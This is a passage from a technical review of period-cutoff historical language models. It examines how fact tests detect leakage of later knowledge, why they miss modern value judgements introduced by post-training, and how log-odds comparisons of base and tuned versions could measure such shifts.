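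The Polish models show a similar boundary in their vocabulary. Kocur wrote sentences in period style around 14 terms from after 1918 and 14 from before. The largest model, with 349 million parameters, needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for the later terms, whereas two modern Polish models predicted the later terms slightly better than the earlier ones. Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter the corpus, so the filter might have caused part of the gap. But a fresh set of 14 terms, including "penicillin" and "helicopter", produced almost the same gap.

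*Lüshi-1840* examines what surprise measures, using a Classical Chinese base model with 983 million parameters trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. The test text was a history compiled between 1914 and 1927 that covers 1645 to 1911 in chronological order. Passages about some years are harder for any model to predict, so the model's developer divided the historical model's surprise by a modern model's surprise on the same passages. This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern models, the same figure was about 1.00.

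The increase was gradual and began before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up most of the corpus's later material end in 1820. In a controlled comparison, the developer trained two smaller models on the same corpus, but added later court records and some later books to one of them. The additions made up only 2.7 per cent of the text but lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models had nearly equal surprise for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s onward, when the added records begin. The probe therefore measures how much the training text overlaps with the sources of the test text, and can't confirm a cutoff at a particular year.

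Testing a model for leaked facts also misses small leaks. After training, the developer searched the corpus for markers that the cleaning had not used and found prefaces from 1914 and 1921, four whole books that may be later than 1840, and thousands of notes by a modern editor. None of the tests on the model would have revealed this material. Even an earlier model, trained on a corpus whose texts were badly dated and which mentioned later emperors' reigns thousands of times, showed the leak on only one test. Given a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, it ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation.

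### Asking about later events

The third check is to ask the model about events directly. Luo and colleagues took the questions for their recall test from HISTORY-EVENT. They dropped events whose description already contained a year and kept only the questions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer correctly, which left 1,744. Gemini then scored the historical models' answers under a strict standard, which required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, and a relaxed standard, which did not require the year.

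| Model | Recall before cutoff, strict (%) | Recall before cutoff, relaxed (%) | Recall after cutoff, strict (%) | Recall after cutoff, relaxed (%) | Surprise after ÷ before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.41 |
| talkie, conversational | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.42 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| TypewriterLM, small instruction set | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.30 |
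| TypewriterLM, large instruction set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.32 |

Historical models fail these questions in recognisable ways. When Kocur prompted the largest Polish model about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described it as a union of dynasties.

On the relaxed standard, talkie's recall of events after its cutoff tripled with post-training, from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent. This doesn't show that its modern teachers taught it about the future. There were 1,025 later events, so correct answers rose only from 3 to 9, which could be chance. Another possibility is that pretraining had leaked a few later facts and post-training only made talkie better at stating them. Its recall of earlier events rose sixfold over the same training, from 8.8 to 53.3 per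 cent. An equal improvement on later events would have turned 3 correct answers into about 18, twice the actual number, so better expression is more than enough to explain the increase.

The larger rise, on earlier events, probably also happened mainly because the model learned how to answer a question. The best evidence is TypewriterLM's small instruction set, which contained only 1,030 examples, with answers drawn from text published before the cutoff. So few examples could hardly have supplied facts about many of the 576 events in TypewriterLM's test, yet relaxed recall more than tripled.

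Experiments on modern models show the mechanism more directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct short answers to factual questions. They removed every test question about a fact in the training set, so the models could not have learned the test answers during this training. Accuracy on the remaining questions still rose by about 27 per cent on average relative to its starting level.

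They then examined where the new correct answers came from. Before training, they had sampled each model 128 times on each question. When the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times, training made it the model's first choice in about half of cases. On one of the tests, the trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained ones did in 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts most of the gap between them had closed. The untrained models could already produce many of the answers but rarely did so on the first try.

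These models could already converse, which may be why they gained much less than talkie. The type of training also matters, since direct preference optimization on a fixed set of answer pairs barely helped. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has to train on its own current answers and that these must include both good and bad ones. Talkie's online version of direct preference optimization met both conditions, though its judge rated how well an answer followed instructions, not whether it was true.

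Other studies also separate what a model has stored from what it writes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 modern models and found that they had stored most of the facts they failed to give. When the models reasoned first, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that a model trained only on Classical Chinese distinguished real from invented history internally, but its writing showed no more doubt about invented history than about real history.

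Post-training could have given talkie some facts, because one stage used conversations with Claude Opus. To find out how many, its developers could remove from the test every event mentioned in the post-training data and see how much of the improvement after post-training remains. If a base model recalls no modern facts, that is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the model may have absorbed facts that the test doesn't elicit.

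### Modern examples that pass as timeless

A model can pass these tests even when modern systems wrote much of its instruction data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models for financial forecasting, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The researchers tuned the models on more than 425,000 requests and answers from present-day collections, including one set that GPT-3 had generated. They first had GPT-4.1 screen each example for anything unavailable or irrelevant before 2000, such as a later company, event or term, and kept only those it passed with full confidence.

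The screen worked well for facts. Across the series, the models correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about major events from before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events. From these results, He and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of leakage, which is what someone forecasting share prices needs to know, but they did not test the models' values.

The screen also rejected subjects that became culturally important only after 1999, so it may have removed some examples about recent moral disputes. It would have been much less likely to catch a changed opinion on an old subject. Suppose an example answer advises a parent never to smack a child. Plenty of people gave that advice in 1999, so it reveals no later knowledge, even though the view has become more common since. If the examples always give this advice, the model will too, but its answers about the events of 2008 will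 be no more accurate than before.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a similar screen, which keeps an example if GPT-5-nano classifies it as "timeless", meaning that it mentions no real events, people or dates, and no popular culture or trending topics. Most examples passed, largely because they concern formatting, mathematics or code, and such material may carry few moral opinions. But a moral rule such as "Parents should not strike their children" could also pass, because it mentions nothing that the screen excludes.

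### Why a judgement escapes the tests

A model's answer to a moral question can reflect modern values and still give a fact test little to detect. For their experiment with talkie, Yakura and colleagues chose 12 moral questions from about 420 candidate wordings. Each had to make sense in 1930, ask for a moral evaluation instead of a fact, and matter both then and now. A model can answer such a question "good" or "bad" without using a date, a name or a new word.

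Some modern judgements use words that can be dated. "Genocide" dates from 1944 and "sexism" from the 1960s, so a word search would flag an answer that used either. But a model can express the same condemnation with older words such as "massacre" or "injustice", and a historical model would tend to do so because it learned its vocabulary from old text.

Surprise is no better at detecting a modern judgement expressed in old words. Kocur found that the Polish for "Second World War" had a surprise of only 0.73 bits per byte under the largest model, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. If the name of a later war can score low, so can a later opinion made of familiar words.

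A rough calculation suggests that a model's values can change with little effect on its surprise at a text. Suppose post-training raises the probability of "not" from 10 to 70 per cent in the sentence "It is not right for one nation to govern another by force", which is about 58 bytes long, and changes nothing else. This reverses the view of empire that the model usually expresses, but it lowers the model's surprise at the sentence by only log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, which is about 0.05 bits per byte. Talkie's average surprise rises by much more after its cutoff, by 0.47 bits per byte. HISTORY-EVENT wouldn't directly register even the smaller change, because it measures surprise at descriptions of events, not at opinions about them.

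The ratio in the last column of the table is less sensitive still. In the version of TypewriterLM tuned on the small set, surprise at events before the cutoff rose by more than half, but surprise at later events rose in proportion, so the ratio stayed at 1.30. This helps when testing the cutoff, because general changes in the model's style cancel out, but it also means that post-training can change a model a great deal without affecting the result.

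Another advantage of fact tests over value tests is that the correct score is known in advance. A model with a 1930 cutoff should know nothing about the New Deal, so one detailed and accurate answer is good evidence of a leak. But it should know arguments against colonial rule, because people published them before 1930. One anti-colonial answer therefore proves nothing, and neither would a hundred unless someone knew how many to expect from the sources. Kocur's choice of marker words raised a small version of this problem. Agitators used the phrase "Polska Rzeczpospolita Ludowa" (Polish People's Republic) between 1905 and 1907, so it isn't a reliable sign of text from the communist period.

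Preference tuning makes the problem worse because the judge only chooses between answers the historical model wrote. Searching the preferred answers for later vocabulary would find only words the model could already produce.

Failing a fact test is some evidence that a model has also absorbed modern values. Talkie knows about the United Nations, so its corpus must contain text from after 1945, and that text probably included some post-war opinions too. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model's values are historical, because it makes large leaks into the pretraining data less likely but is almost no evidence about the preferences of the models that helped with post-training.

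### Why nobody has simply tested for values instead

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could have missed later social values in TypewriterLM, because finding them "requires eliciting and judging specific responses". Both steps are much easier for events. The questions and correct years in HISTORY-EVENT came from Wikipedia, and Gemini could score thousands of answers by comparing them with a reference. For values, a researcher has to choose the questions, get a definite answer from the model, and decide what answer its historical sources would have led it to give.

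Kocur ran into both difficulties when checking the largest Polish model for prejudice. To avoid raising the subject in the prompt, Kocur gave the model 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. Only 320 of the continuations mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these against a written definition of prejudice and judged that 3 met it. With so few cases, the rate is very uncertain, and the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about seven times the lower end.

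Automated judges could have scored all the continuations, but they disagreed about what counted as prejudice. Five present-day language models applied the same written definition to 301 continuations from an earlier version of the screen, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. Kocur therefore relied only on the hand reading. The models would presumably have agreed on a factual question, such as whether an answer gave the right year for the fall of the Berlin Wall.

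## How can value judgements be measured before and after post-training?

To measure value contamination, researchers can ask a model the same moral question before and after post-training and compare the stances. This is awkward because a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Researchers have compared base and tuned versions of historical models on recall, surprise and period style, but no one appears to have published a comparison of their values. However, a suitable set of questions exists, as do pairs of released models to try them on.

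### Unfinished sentences from old opinion polls

In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money in business or industry if her husband could support her. For their experiment with talkie, Yakura and colleagues turned this question into an unfinished sentence, or stem. It begins "A married woman taking a paying job", adds that her husband can already support the household, and stops at the word "is". Both a base model and a conversational model can complete this stem with a verdict.

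The final set had 12 stems on subjects such as contraception, capital punishment, spanking, euthanasia and interracial marriage. Eight came from Gallup questions first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969, and four came from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972.

One selection rule excluded questions that touch on morals without asking for a moral judgement. The researchers rejected a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because changes in the answers would reflect medical research. They also rejected one about whether people had been to church that week, because it asks about behaviour. A 1954 question referred to a Supreme Court ruling too recent for a model trained on text up to 1930, so they reworded it to name the practice at issue, teaching children of different races in the same schools. Another rule barred moral words from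 the stems. Gallup asked in 1969 whether sex before marriage was wrong, but the stem names only the act and leaves the judgement to the model.

The researchers also tried the stems on talkie and rewrote those it misinterpreted. The model continued "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth, so they added "deliberately". Misreadings like this could easily spoil a comparison of two versions. If the base version took the stem to mean childbirth and the tuned version took it to mean abortion, the verdict would change for a reason unrelated to values.

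Yakura and colleagues sampled each model 25 times per stem and chose one answer, favouring the side the model took most often. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 items. For example, the answer chosen for Talkie on spanking was that it is justifiable because it prevents the child from doing worse.

The design probably made the contrast larger than it would be on moral questions in general. The researchers ranked the General Social Survey questions by how far public agreement had moved over the years, which favours subjects where past and present views differ. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Without that restriction, some of the ten disagreements might have been between a verdict and a refusal to give one.

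Yakura and colleagues afterwards compared the side talkie took on each of the eight Gallup items with public opinion in the oldest available poll on that item, and the two matched on five. Random guessing would do at least as well more than a third of the time. The polls were also taken after talkie's cutoff, more than thirty years after it in the case of abortion. The researchers therefore treat the matches as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against public opinion in 1930.

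### Which version of talkie gave the verdicts?

The verdicts probably came from talkie's base version, although participants in the experiment chatted with the instruction-tuned version. In an appendix on how they collected the verdicts, Yakura and colleagues write that the historical model "has no instruction tuning and cannot be instructed". When they told it to avoid circular reasoning, its answers included words from the instruction and were still circular, which is typical of a base model.

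If so, the ten disagreements are between an untuned historical model and a tuned modern one. They are some evidence that talkie acquired views from its pretraining text that differ from a present-day assistant's, but they don't show whether those views remain in its conversational version.

The researchers also used the base version to measure the probability of the sentence endings that participants wrote when predicting the model's answers. As a check, they attached endings to the wrong stems, and the average negative log-probability per token rose from 4.6 to 5.4 (natural log). The base version's probabilities therefore depend on whether an ending suits its stem, which any likelihood test of values requires. But the researchers applied this measure only to text written by people, and did not compare the value judgements of the base and tuned versions.

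Before and after working with their assigned model, the 240 participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. If the verdicts came from the base version, post-training could have influenced the talkie group only through the free conversations, which makes contamination a smaller worry for this result.

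Yakura and colleagues set four requirements for a valid experiment on how people respond to a historical model. The same requirements can guide a comparison of a model before and after tuning, as the last column suggests.

| Requirement | How an experiment can fail it | What a before-and-after test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Readers take the model's output for what people of the period believed | A description of the corpus, and claims limited to what its text makes likely |
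| Temporal integrity | Later information enters through a prompt, a filter or some other part of the finished system | Tests of the tuned version as people use it, covering opinions as well as facts |
| Interaction specification | The choice of prompts or answers creates the contrast that the study reports | Stems, endings and scoring rules chosen before anyone sees the results |
| Comparative attribution | The two models also differ in size, style or fluency | Two versions that differ only in their post-training |

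The last requirement was the hardest for Yakura and colleagues to meet, because no available modern model differs from talkie only in its cutoff. A before-and-after test comes much closer, since the base and tuned versions of talkie have the same size and pretraining text. However, tuning changes a model's style as well as its opinions.

### Comparing the odds of two endings

Because a language model assigns a probability to any text, researchers can measure its leaning without having it write anything. They take a stem s and two endings that differ only in stance, such as "proper" and "improper", and calculate

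L = ln P(proper | s) − ln P(improper | s),

where P(proper | s) is the probability the model gives to "proper" after the stem. If an ending has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over those tokens. L is the log-odds of approval. It is zero when the two endings are equally likely and positive when approval is more likely. Approval's share of the two is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−L)).

The researchers do this for both versions of the model and subtract:

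shift = L(tuned) − L(base).

In an invented example, the base version gives the stem about the married woman an L of −1.2, so "proper" gets 23 per cent of the two endings' combined probability. The tuned version gives it an L of +0.4, which raises that share to 60 per cent. Post-training therefore raised L by 1.6, multiplying the odds of approval by exp(1.6), or about 5.

Log-odds allow a fair comparison between views that start out rare and views that start out common. The same shift of 1.6 in log-odds raises a share of 23 per cent to 60, a share of 1 per cent to 5, and a share of 90 per cent to 98. In percentage points, the last two changes look much smaller than the first.

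The scale also matches the formula for ideal preference tuning, which multiplies the odds by exp(reward gap ÷ β). If preference tuning caused the whole shift and reached its ideal solution, a shift of 1.6 with β at 0.1 would imply a reward gap of 0.16. A judge with that gap would prefer the approving answer in only 54 per cent of direct comparisons. Real training can differ greatly from the ideal, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that the test could detect the effect of a preference too slight to notice in the judge's own choices.

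One word in a pair of endings may be more common in old print than the other. A constant preference for the more common word cancels out in the subtraction, but tuning might also change how readily the model uses particular words. Using several pairs, such as "right" and "wrong" or "commendable" and "blameworthy", reduces the risk that one word accounts for the result.

A test with only two endings can also miss a move towards neutrality. Suppose the tuned model nearly always continues the stem with "a matter for the couple to settle". "Proper" and "improper" might both become rare while their relative odds stayed the same, and the measured shift would then be zero. GPT-5.5's tendency not to choose a side suggests that this could happen often in models tuned with present-day help. Researchers should therefore report the combined probability of the two endings and track a group of neutral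 endings.

Survey-style questions would be a poor substitute for this test, because base models handle them badly, whereas they can complete a sentence without instruction tuning. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how modern models represent different kinds of goodness, measured base models only through their internal activations because these models performed poorly on rating scales. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned modern base models on answers to opinion surveys, but they had to instruction-tune every model first, partly to teach it to reply with an option's number.

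### Separating a change of values from other changes

Post-training alters a model's probabilities on every subject, and a tuned model may use approving words more readily in general. *Value Entanglement* found that modern models' internal measure of moral goodness was correlated with their measures of correct grammar and economic value, in both base and tuned versions. A general increase in approval might therefore look like a moral change.

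Control items without moral content, such as "Storing apples in a cool, dry room is" with the same pair of endings, can reveal such a drift. If L rises by an average of 0.5 across these items, only 1.1 of the 1.6 in the example is specific to married women's work, and the tuned model's corrected share of approval is just under half instead of 60 per cent. A study should report both figures, because the uncorrected one still describes the answers a user would get.

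As another check, the test could include a reversed stem, in which a married woman refuses a paid job because her husband can support her. If tuning has made the model more favourable to women's employment, its approval of the refusal should fall, or rise less than its approval of accepting the job. If both rise equally, the model has probably just become more agreeable.

Testing several paraphrases of a question shows how much the result depends on its wording. Liu and colleagues expanded each of their survey questions into 25 variants with the same meaning to use as training data, but the technique would also work for testing. If ten paraphrases of the stem gave an average shift of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.7. That would make the direction of the shift fairly clear but leave its size uncertain. Someone who knows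 the period should write or check the paraphrases, because a present-day model might produce wordings that are unusual in a 1930 model's training data.

The prompt format must also be the same for both versions. A tuned model normally receives a request inside markers that show who is speaking, but a base model has never seen these markers, so a fair comparison gives both versions the bare stem. However, tuning may have taught the model to express modern opinions only when it speaks as an assistant, and the bare stem would then miss the change that users encounter. The tuned version should therefore also get the stem as a request in a conversation, with that result reported separately.

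Researchers can measure the probabilities a model assigns to fixed endings without sampling, but they also need freely written answers to find out what a verdict means. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, talkie answered that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because racial differences harm harmony. This could be a moral objection or a prediction of unhappiness, and the stated reason only partly settles which. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. If a model's true approval rate is 60 per cent, the rate in a sample of 25 answers can easily fall anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, while the rate in a sample of 400 will usually be within 5 points of the true rate.

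A less obvious mistake is to compare the tuned model with the wrong base version. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the parameters of the smallest instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, a modern open model, were almost nothing like those of the released base version. They closely resembled those of a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, so the study used that checkpoint as its "before" model. Similarly, comparing the filtered version of GPT-1900 with the original base model would mix the effects of the instruction data with those of the extra pretraining on physics texts.

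Talkie offers a simpler comparison because talkie-lm has released both a base and an instruction-tuned version. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues list a base model and several versions of it tuned on different instruction data. A researcher could use these to test whether two sets of period answers, chosen with modern help, shifted the same opinions.

A shift counts as contamination only if it moves towards present-day preferences, and Talkie's modern twin could help to establish whether it does. If the twin's L for the stem about the married woman were +2.0, the hypothetical shift from −1.2 to +0.4 would cover half the distance between the two base models. The twin exists only as a base model, so it can show what present-day web text makes likely, but not how the same post-training would have changed a modern model.

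Researchers could also look for changes in a model's internal activations. Yu and colleagues found that the layer in which a model distinguished moral subjects most clearly could differ between its base and tuned versions. They also compared both versions at the base model's best layer, to separate changes in the strength of the distinction from changes in its location. This method can show that post-training altered how a model distinguishes loyalty from other subjects, but the log-odds test more directly measures whether the model became more or less favourable to loyalty.

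### What *Chronologic* measured in both versions of talkie

The most detailed published comparison of talkie before and after post-training comes from the benchmark *Chronologic*. Underwood and colleagues took its questions from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. They looked for writers whom other collections neglect, and the sources include a formerly enslaved man's autobiography and English-language books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Each question comes with a short description of its context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The correct answers are nearly always passages from period texts, while the wrong ones are taken from other old texts or written by people or modern language models.

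In the likelihood part of the benchmark, the researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that a model gives to each answer, and count the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. In the free-writing part, other models assess the content and style of the model's writing.

| Measure | talkie, base | talkie, conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: missing passages (% correct) | 39.5 | 37.4 |
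| Likelihood: passages for a given context (% correct) | 24.9 | 23.8 |
| Likelihood: knowledge and inference (% correct) | 44.0 | 25.1 |
| Free writing: knowledge and inference (0–100) | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Free writing: date fidelity (0–100) | 54.4 | 87.7 |
| Free writing: average dating error (years) | 30.2 | 12.6 |

Post-training probably didn't make talkie lose much of its knowledge, even though its knowledge score fell from 44.0 to 25.1. In the free-writing results, the conversational version scored about the same as the base version on the same kind of question. Tuning may instead have changed which forms of answer the model treats as probable. For example, one question asks what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain, and the reference answer is just "Duke Of Anjou". A model that has learned to reply in full sentences could give a bare title less probability without having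 lost the fact. Underwood and colleagues don't test this explanation.

If tuning can lower a likelihood score by 19 points while leaving free answers almost unchanged, a shift in the odds of two endings in a test of values might also reflect their form more than the model's opinions. Matching the endings closely in form reduces this risk. The answers in *Chronologic* were not designed to match and can differ a good deal in length and style.

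Date fidelity measures whether a model's prose suits the year that the question specifies. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate publication dates from 66,000 passages, with 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. They then compared the classifier's error on each of the model's answers with its errors on real passages of similar date and length, and recorded where the answer ranked among them. If the model wrote exactly like the period, these ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is

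f = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) ÷ (0.5 − W₀)),

where W is the distance between the actual ranks and an even spread, and W₀ is the average distance for samples of real period prose. A score of 100 means that the classifier's errors on the model's prose follow the same pattern as its errors on real prose.

Talkie's rise from 54.4 to 87.7 shows that post-training does not always make a historical model's writing less true to its period. The base version's output probably depended too little on the requested date and resembled the later texts that dominate its corpus. The tuned version follows the question more closely.

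Neither result measures the model's value judgements about empire or divorce. Philip V's title involves no moral judgement, and a date classifier doesn't measure which side an answer takes, since a sentence in favour of Indian self-government can have the vocabulary and rhythm of 1885 as easily as one against it. Style and outlook do overlap somewhat. Underwood and colleagues contrast an 1888 textbook's "real cause" of the flow of blood with a modern model's "primary driver", and point out that the older phrase implies a single cause.

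Some *Chronologic* questions could be adapted to test values. The question about Thomas Babington Macaulay and Western education in India has one answer from an Indian nationalist and another from a colonial commission. Researchers could remove the description of the intended writer and see whether tuning raised the probability of the nationalist's answer relative to the commission's. Both answers would be authentic rather than invented, but they differ in wording, so control items would be essential.

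Underwood and colleagues suggest a related experiment, which would take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country or kind of writing. They judge that no model they tested scored well enough to be a firm basis for this. Even talkie's base version picked the right passage for a given context only about a quarter of the time. Comparing two versions of one model is less demanding, because neither version has to represent the period accurately, but a weak model's probabilities will still be noisy.

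### How stable are a model's survey answers?

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four modern chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. He compared their answers with those of people in several countries, using the squared difference between average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the United States and Britain was 0.009, and the largest difference between any two countries in the study was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

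Changing how a model produces its answers could greatly affect its measured values. When one Mistral model explained its reasoning first and its answers were sampled in the ordinary way, it differed from American opinion by 0.022. When it always chose the most probable next token, the difference was 0.188, even though its parameters were the same. A study that used one procedure for a base model and another for its tuned version could therefore report a large change in values that post-training had not caused.

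Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer and collecting dozens of samples. A historical base model can't follow the first piece of advice reliably. Liu and colleagues' experiments show why this matters. They tuned models on mixtures of two groups' survey answers, such as those of Democrats and Republicans, and calculated an agreement score

A = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer. When models answered at once, they favoured the larger group by more than its share of the training examples. When they reasoned first, their scores stayed close to that share. The log-odds of an immediate verdict could likewise exaggerate the lean that appears in a tuned model's considered answers.

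Counting only a model's top choice could also have produced this exaggeration, because the score is the same whether the model gives its top answers slightly more probability than the alternatives or all of it. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores from the models' full distributions of answers and found the same pattern. A study of a historical model should include the same check.

Two models with similar scores can also differ in how easily their views can be shifted. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an intervention at the time of questioning flipped 2 per cent of the answers of models that had leaned Republican since their first stage of tuning, but 10 per cent for models that had begun neutral and acquired the same lean later. Trying to push a tuned historical model back towards its old opinion, as well as scoring it, might therefore reveal differences that a single score would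 miss.

Average answers can also hide errors in how a model combines opinions. Libovický therefore also measured how strongly answers to different questions were correlated. The Mistral setup that came closest to average American opinion had answers that were too rigidly correlated, and their pattern differed from the American one much more than any two countries' patterns differed from each other. For a historical model, researchers would want to know whether support for women's suffrage goes with support for empire across repeated answers, as it did for some campaigners, and whether post-training changes this. A model could keep the right average on both subjects but combine views on them as people do today.

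### Estimating opinion before there were polls

Gallup's polls begin in 1935, so no national survey can confirm what people thought at talkie's cutoff. The gap is wider for TypewriterLM, whose text ends in 1913. The lack of polls limits claims about historical populations much more than it limits a before-and-after test, which uses the base model as its starting point.

A researcher comparing a model with past populations might ask a present-day model to estimate the missing survey answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested such estimates against real surveys. In one example, a model had to imagine adults in Argentina in 2017 and give a probability for each point on a ten-point scale of how justifiable homosexuality is. As the title indicates, such estimates are less trustworthy for change over time than for differences between countries. Estimates for 1913 would have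 even less support, because nobody could check them.

### Modern judges and old prose

The cheapest way to classify the stance of freely written answers is to use a present-day model. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested how well such models read old documents. They gave six models passages about the weather from German sources written between 1500 and 2000, and asked them to estimate how warm or cold the month had been on a scale from −3 to +3. Climate historians had already assigned a value to each month.

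All six models gave estimates that were too cold for the earlier centuries and too warm for the later ones, with the error rising by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Removing years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" made almost no difference in the four models retested. Creanga and Dinu take this as a sign that present-day assumptions influenced the readings, though the passages kept their old spelling, which could still have revealed their age.

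The study concerns temperature, and a judge might make larger or smaller errors about moral stance. The measured trend would hardly affect a comparison of talkie's two versions, because the average dating error of their prose differs by about 18 years, and even the steepest trend would change a reading by only 0.06 points over that interval. The trend would be a more serious problem for a study that compared moral attitudes in models with cutoffs a century apart. Date explained only a small part of the errors, so a judge's other mistakes could matter more for any single answer.

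Claude models helped to train talkie and also score *Chronologic*. Underwood and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark the simpler free-writing questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to mark the harder ones. Levine and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in talkie's preference tuning. Talkie's tuning may have taught it to write in ways that Claude models reward, so its improvement on the writing tasks, from 12.6 to 32.9, could be larger than an unrelated judge would find. Date fidelity avoids this problem because a separately trained classifier measures it.

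Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that they would need another judge to evaluate Anthropic's own models, and the same precaution would make sense for talkie. Their check with six human readers is partly reassuring, because on 90 pairs of answers from the tested models, the readers agreed with the benchmark's ranking about as often (69 per cent) as they agreed with one another (67 per cent). But the check covered the models in general, and Claude could favour talkie's tuned version without changing those figures much.

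A judge with the same preferences as talkie's trainer might rate a modern opinion as neutral and miss the contamination. Researchers could use a judge from another company, hide which version wrote each answer, and have historians grade a sample of the answers. The log-odds test needs no judge at this stage, because the researcher decides in advance which ending expresses approval and which expresses condemnation.

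## When a historical model sounds modern, how can the source of the judgement be found?

Suppose a tuned historical model answers that a married woman may properly take a paid job even if her husband can support her. Post-training could have caused that judgement, but so could a modern document that leaked into the training data, an early feminist's book or the way someone asked the question. Comparing the model's answers before and after tuning shows how far its stance moved, but finding the source takes further tests.

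### Five explanations and what they predict

Pretraining leakage is the most obvious possible source of the judgement other than post-training. If the corpus contains misdated text from the 1970s, the base model may already have learned, before post-training, to approve of a married woman having a job.

The model may instead be repeating a dissenting view of the period. In *Women and Economics* (1898), Charlotte Perkins Gilman argued that wives' economic dependence on their husbands harmed women and society. Her book is old enough for both TypewriterLM and talkie to have learned from it.

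A model could also reach a modern-sounding conclusion from principles that were common in its sources. Jeremy Bentham argued in an essay of about 1785 that the principle of utility gave no good reason to punish sex between men. He never published the essay, and it did not appear in full until 1978, but his printed works explain the principle at length. A model trained on those works might draw the same conclusion, and most readers would take it for a modern one.

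Post-training can give a model a new view or make it express an existing one more often. The prompt may also suggest the answer. Someone who asks whether a wife has "a right to a career" is using reformers' vocabulary, and a model trained to continue text will tend to answer as reformers did.

| Explanation | Base model | Corpus | Across training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining leakage | Already gives the view, perhaps with later facts | Contains the view in documents from after the cutoff | Present from the start, though tuning may make it easier to state |
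| Dissenting view of the period | Gives the view in some continuations, with period reasons | Contains the view and its reasons in documents from before the cutoff | Stays near the base model's share |
| Conclusion from period principles | Gives the view mainly when the prompt states the principles | Contains the principles but not the conclusion | Grows as the model gets better at following arguments, whatever the judge |
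| Post-training | Gives the view less often than the tuned model, or never | May or may not contain the view | Rises at a particular stage, by an amount that depends on the examples or the judge |
| Wording of the prompt | Gives the view under some wordings only | Contains the view in the kinds of text that the wording resembles | Varies with the wording at every stage |

These predictions will not hold in every case, and several explanations can be true at once. Base models are also poor at producing what they have learned, so failing to find a view in the base model's continuations is weaker evidence than finding it.

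### Varying the prompt

Wording is the easiest explanation to test, because no retraining is needed. Luo and colleagues found that the era of a prompt's language affects the accuracy of some historical models. They had a modern model rewrite 2,048 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, in older prose, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed. These questions did not ask for opinions, but a researcher could use the same method to ask about the married woman in the English of 1910 and of 2026. If approval appears only in answer to the modern wording, the wording is at least part of the cause.

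Post-training may also make a model more likely to change its answers when a question appeals to authority. In the pseudonymous blog post *Talkie May 1 Retrospective*, bigsnarfdude (2026) gave 30 multiple-choice questions on Victorian subjects to talkie's base and tuned versions and to the base model of its modern twin, with and without such an appeal. An appeal to a committee changed 11 of the tuned version's 30 answers, 4 of the base version's and 2 of the twin's, a difference that could be due to chance. The tuned version also changed more answers than the base version under each of the four other kinds of appeal, but these tests all used the same 30 questions.

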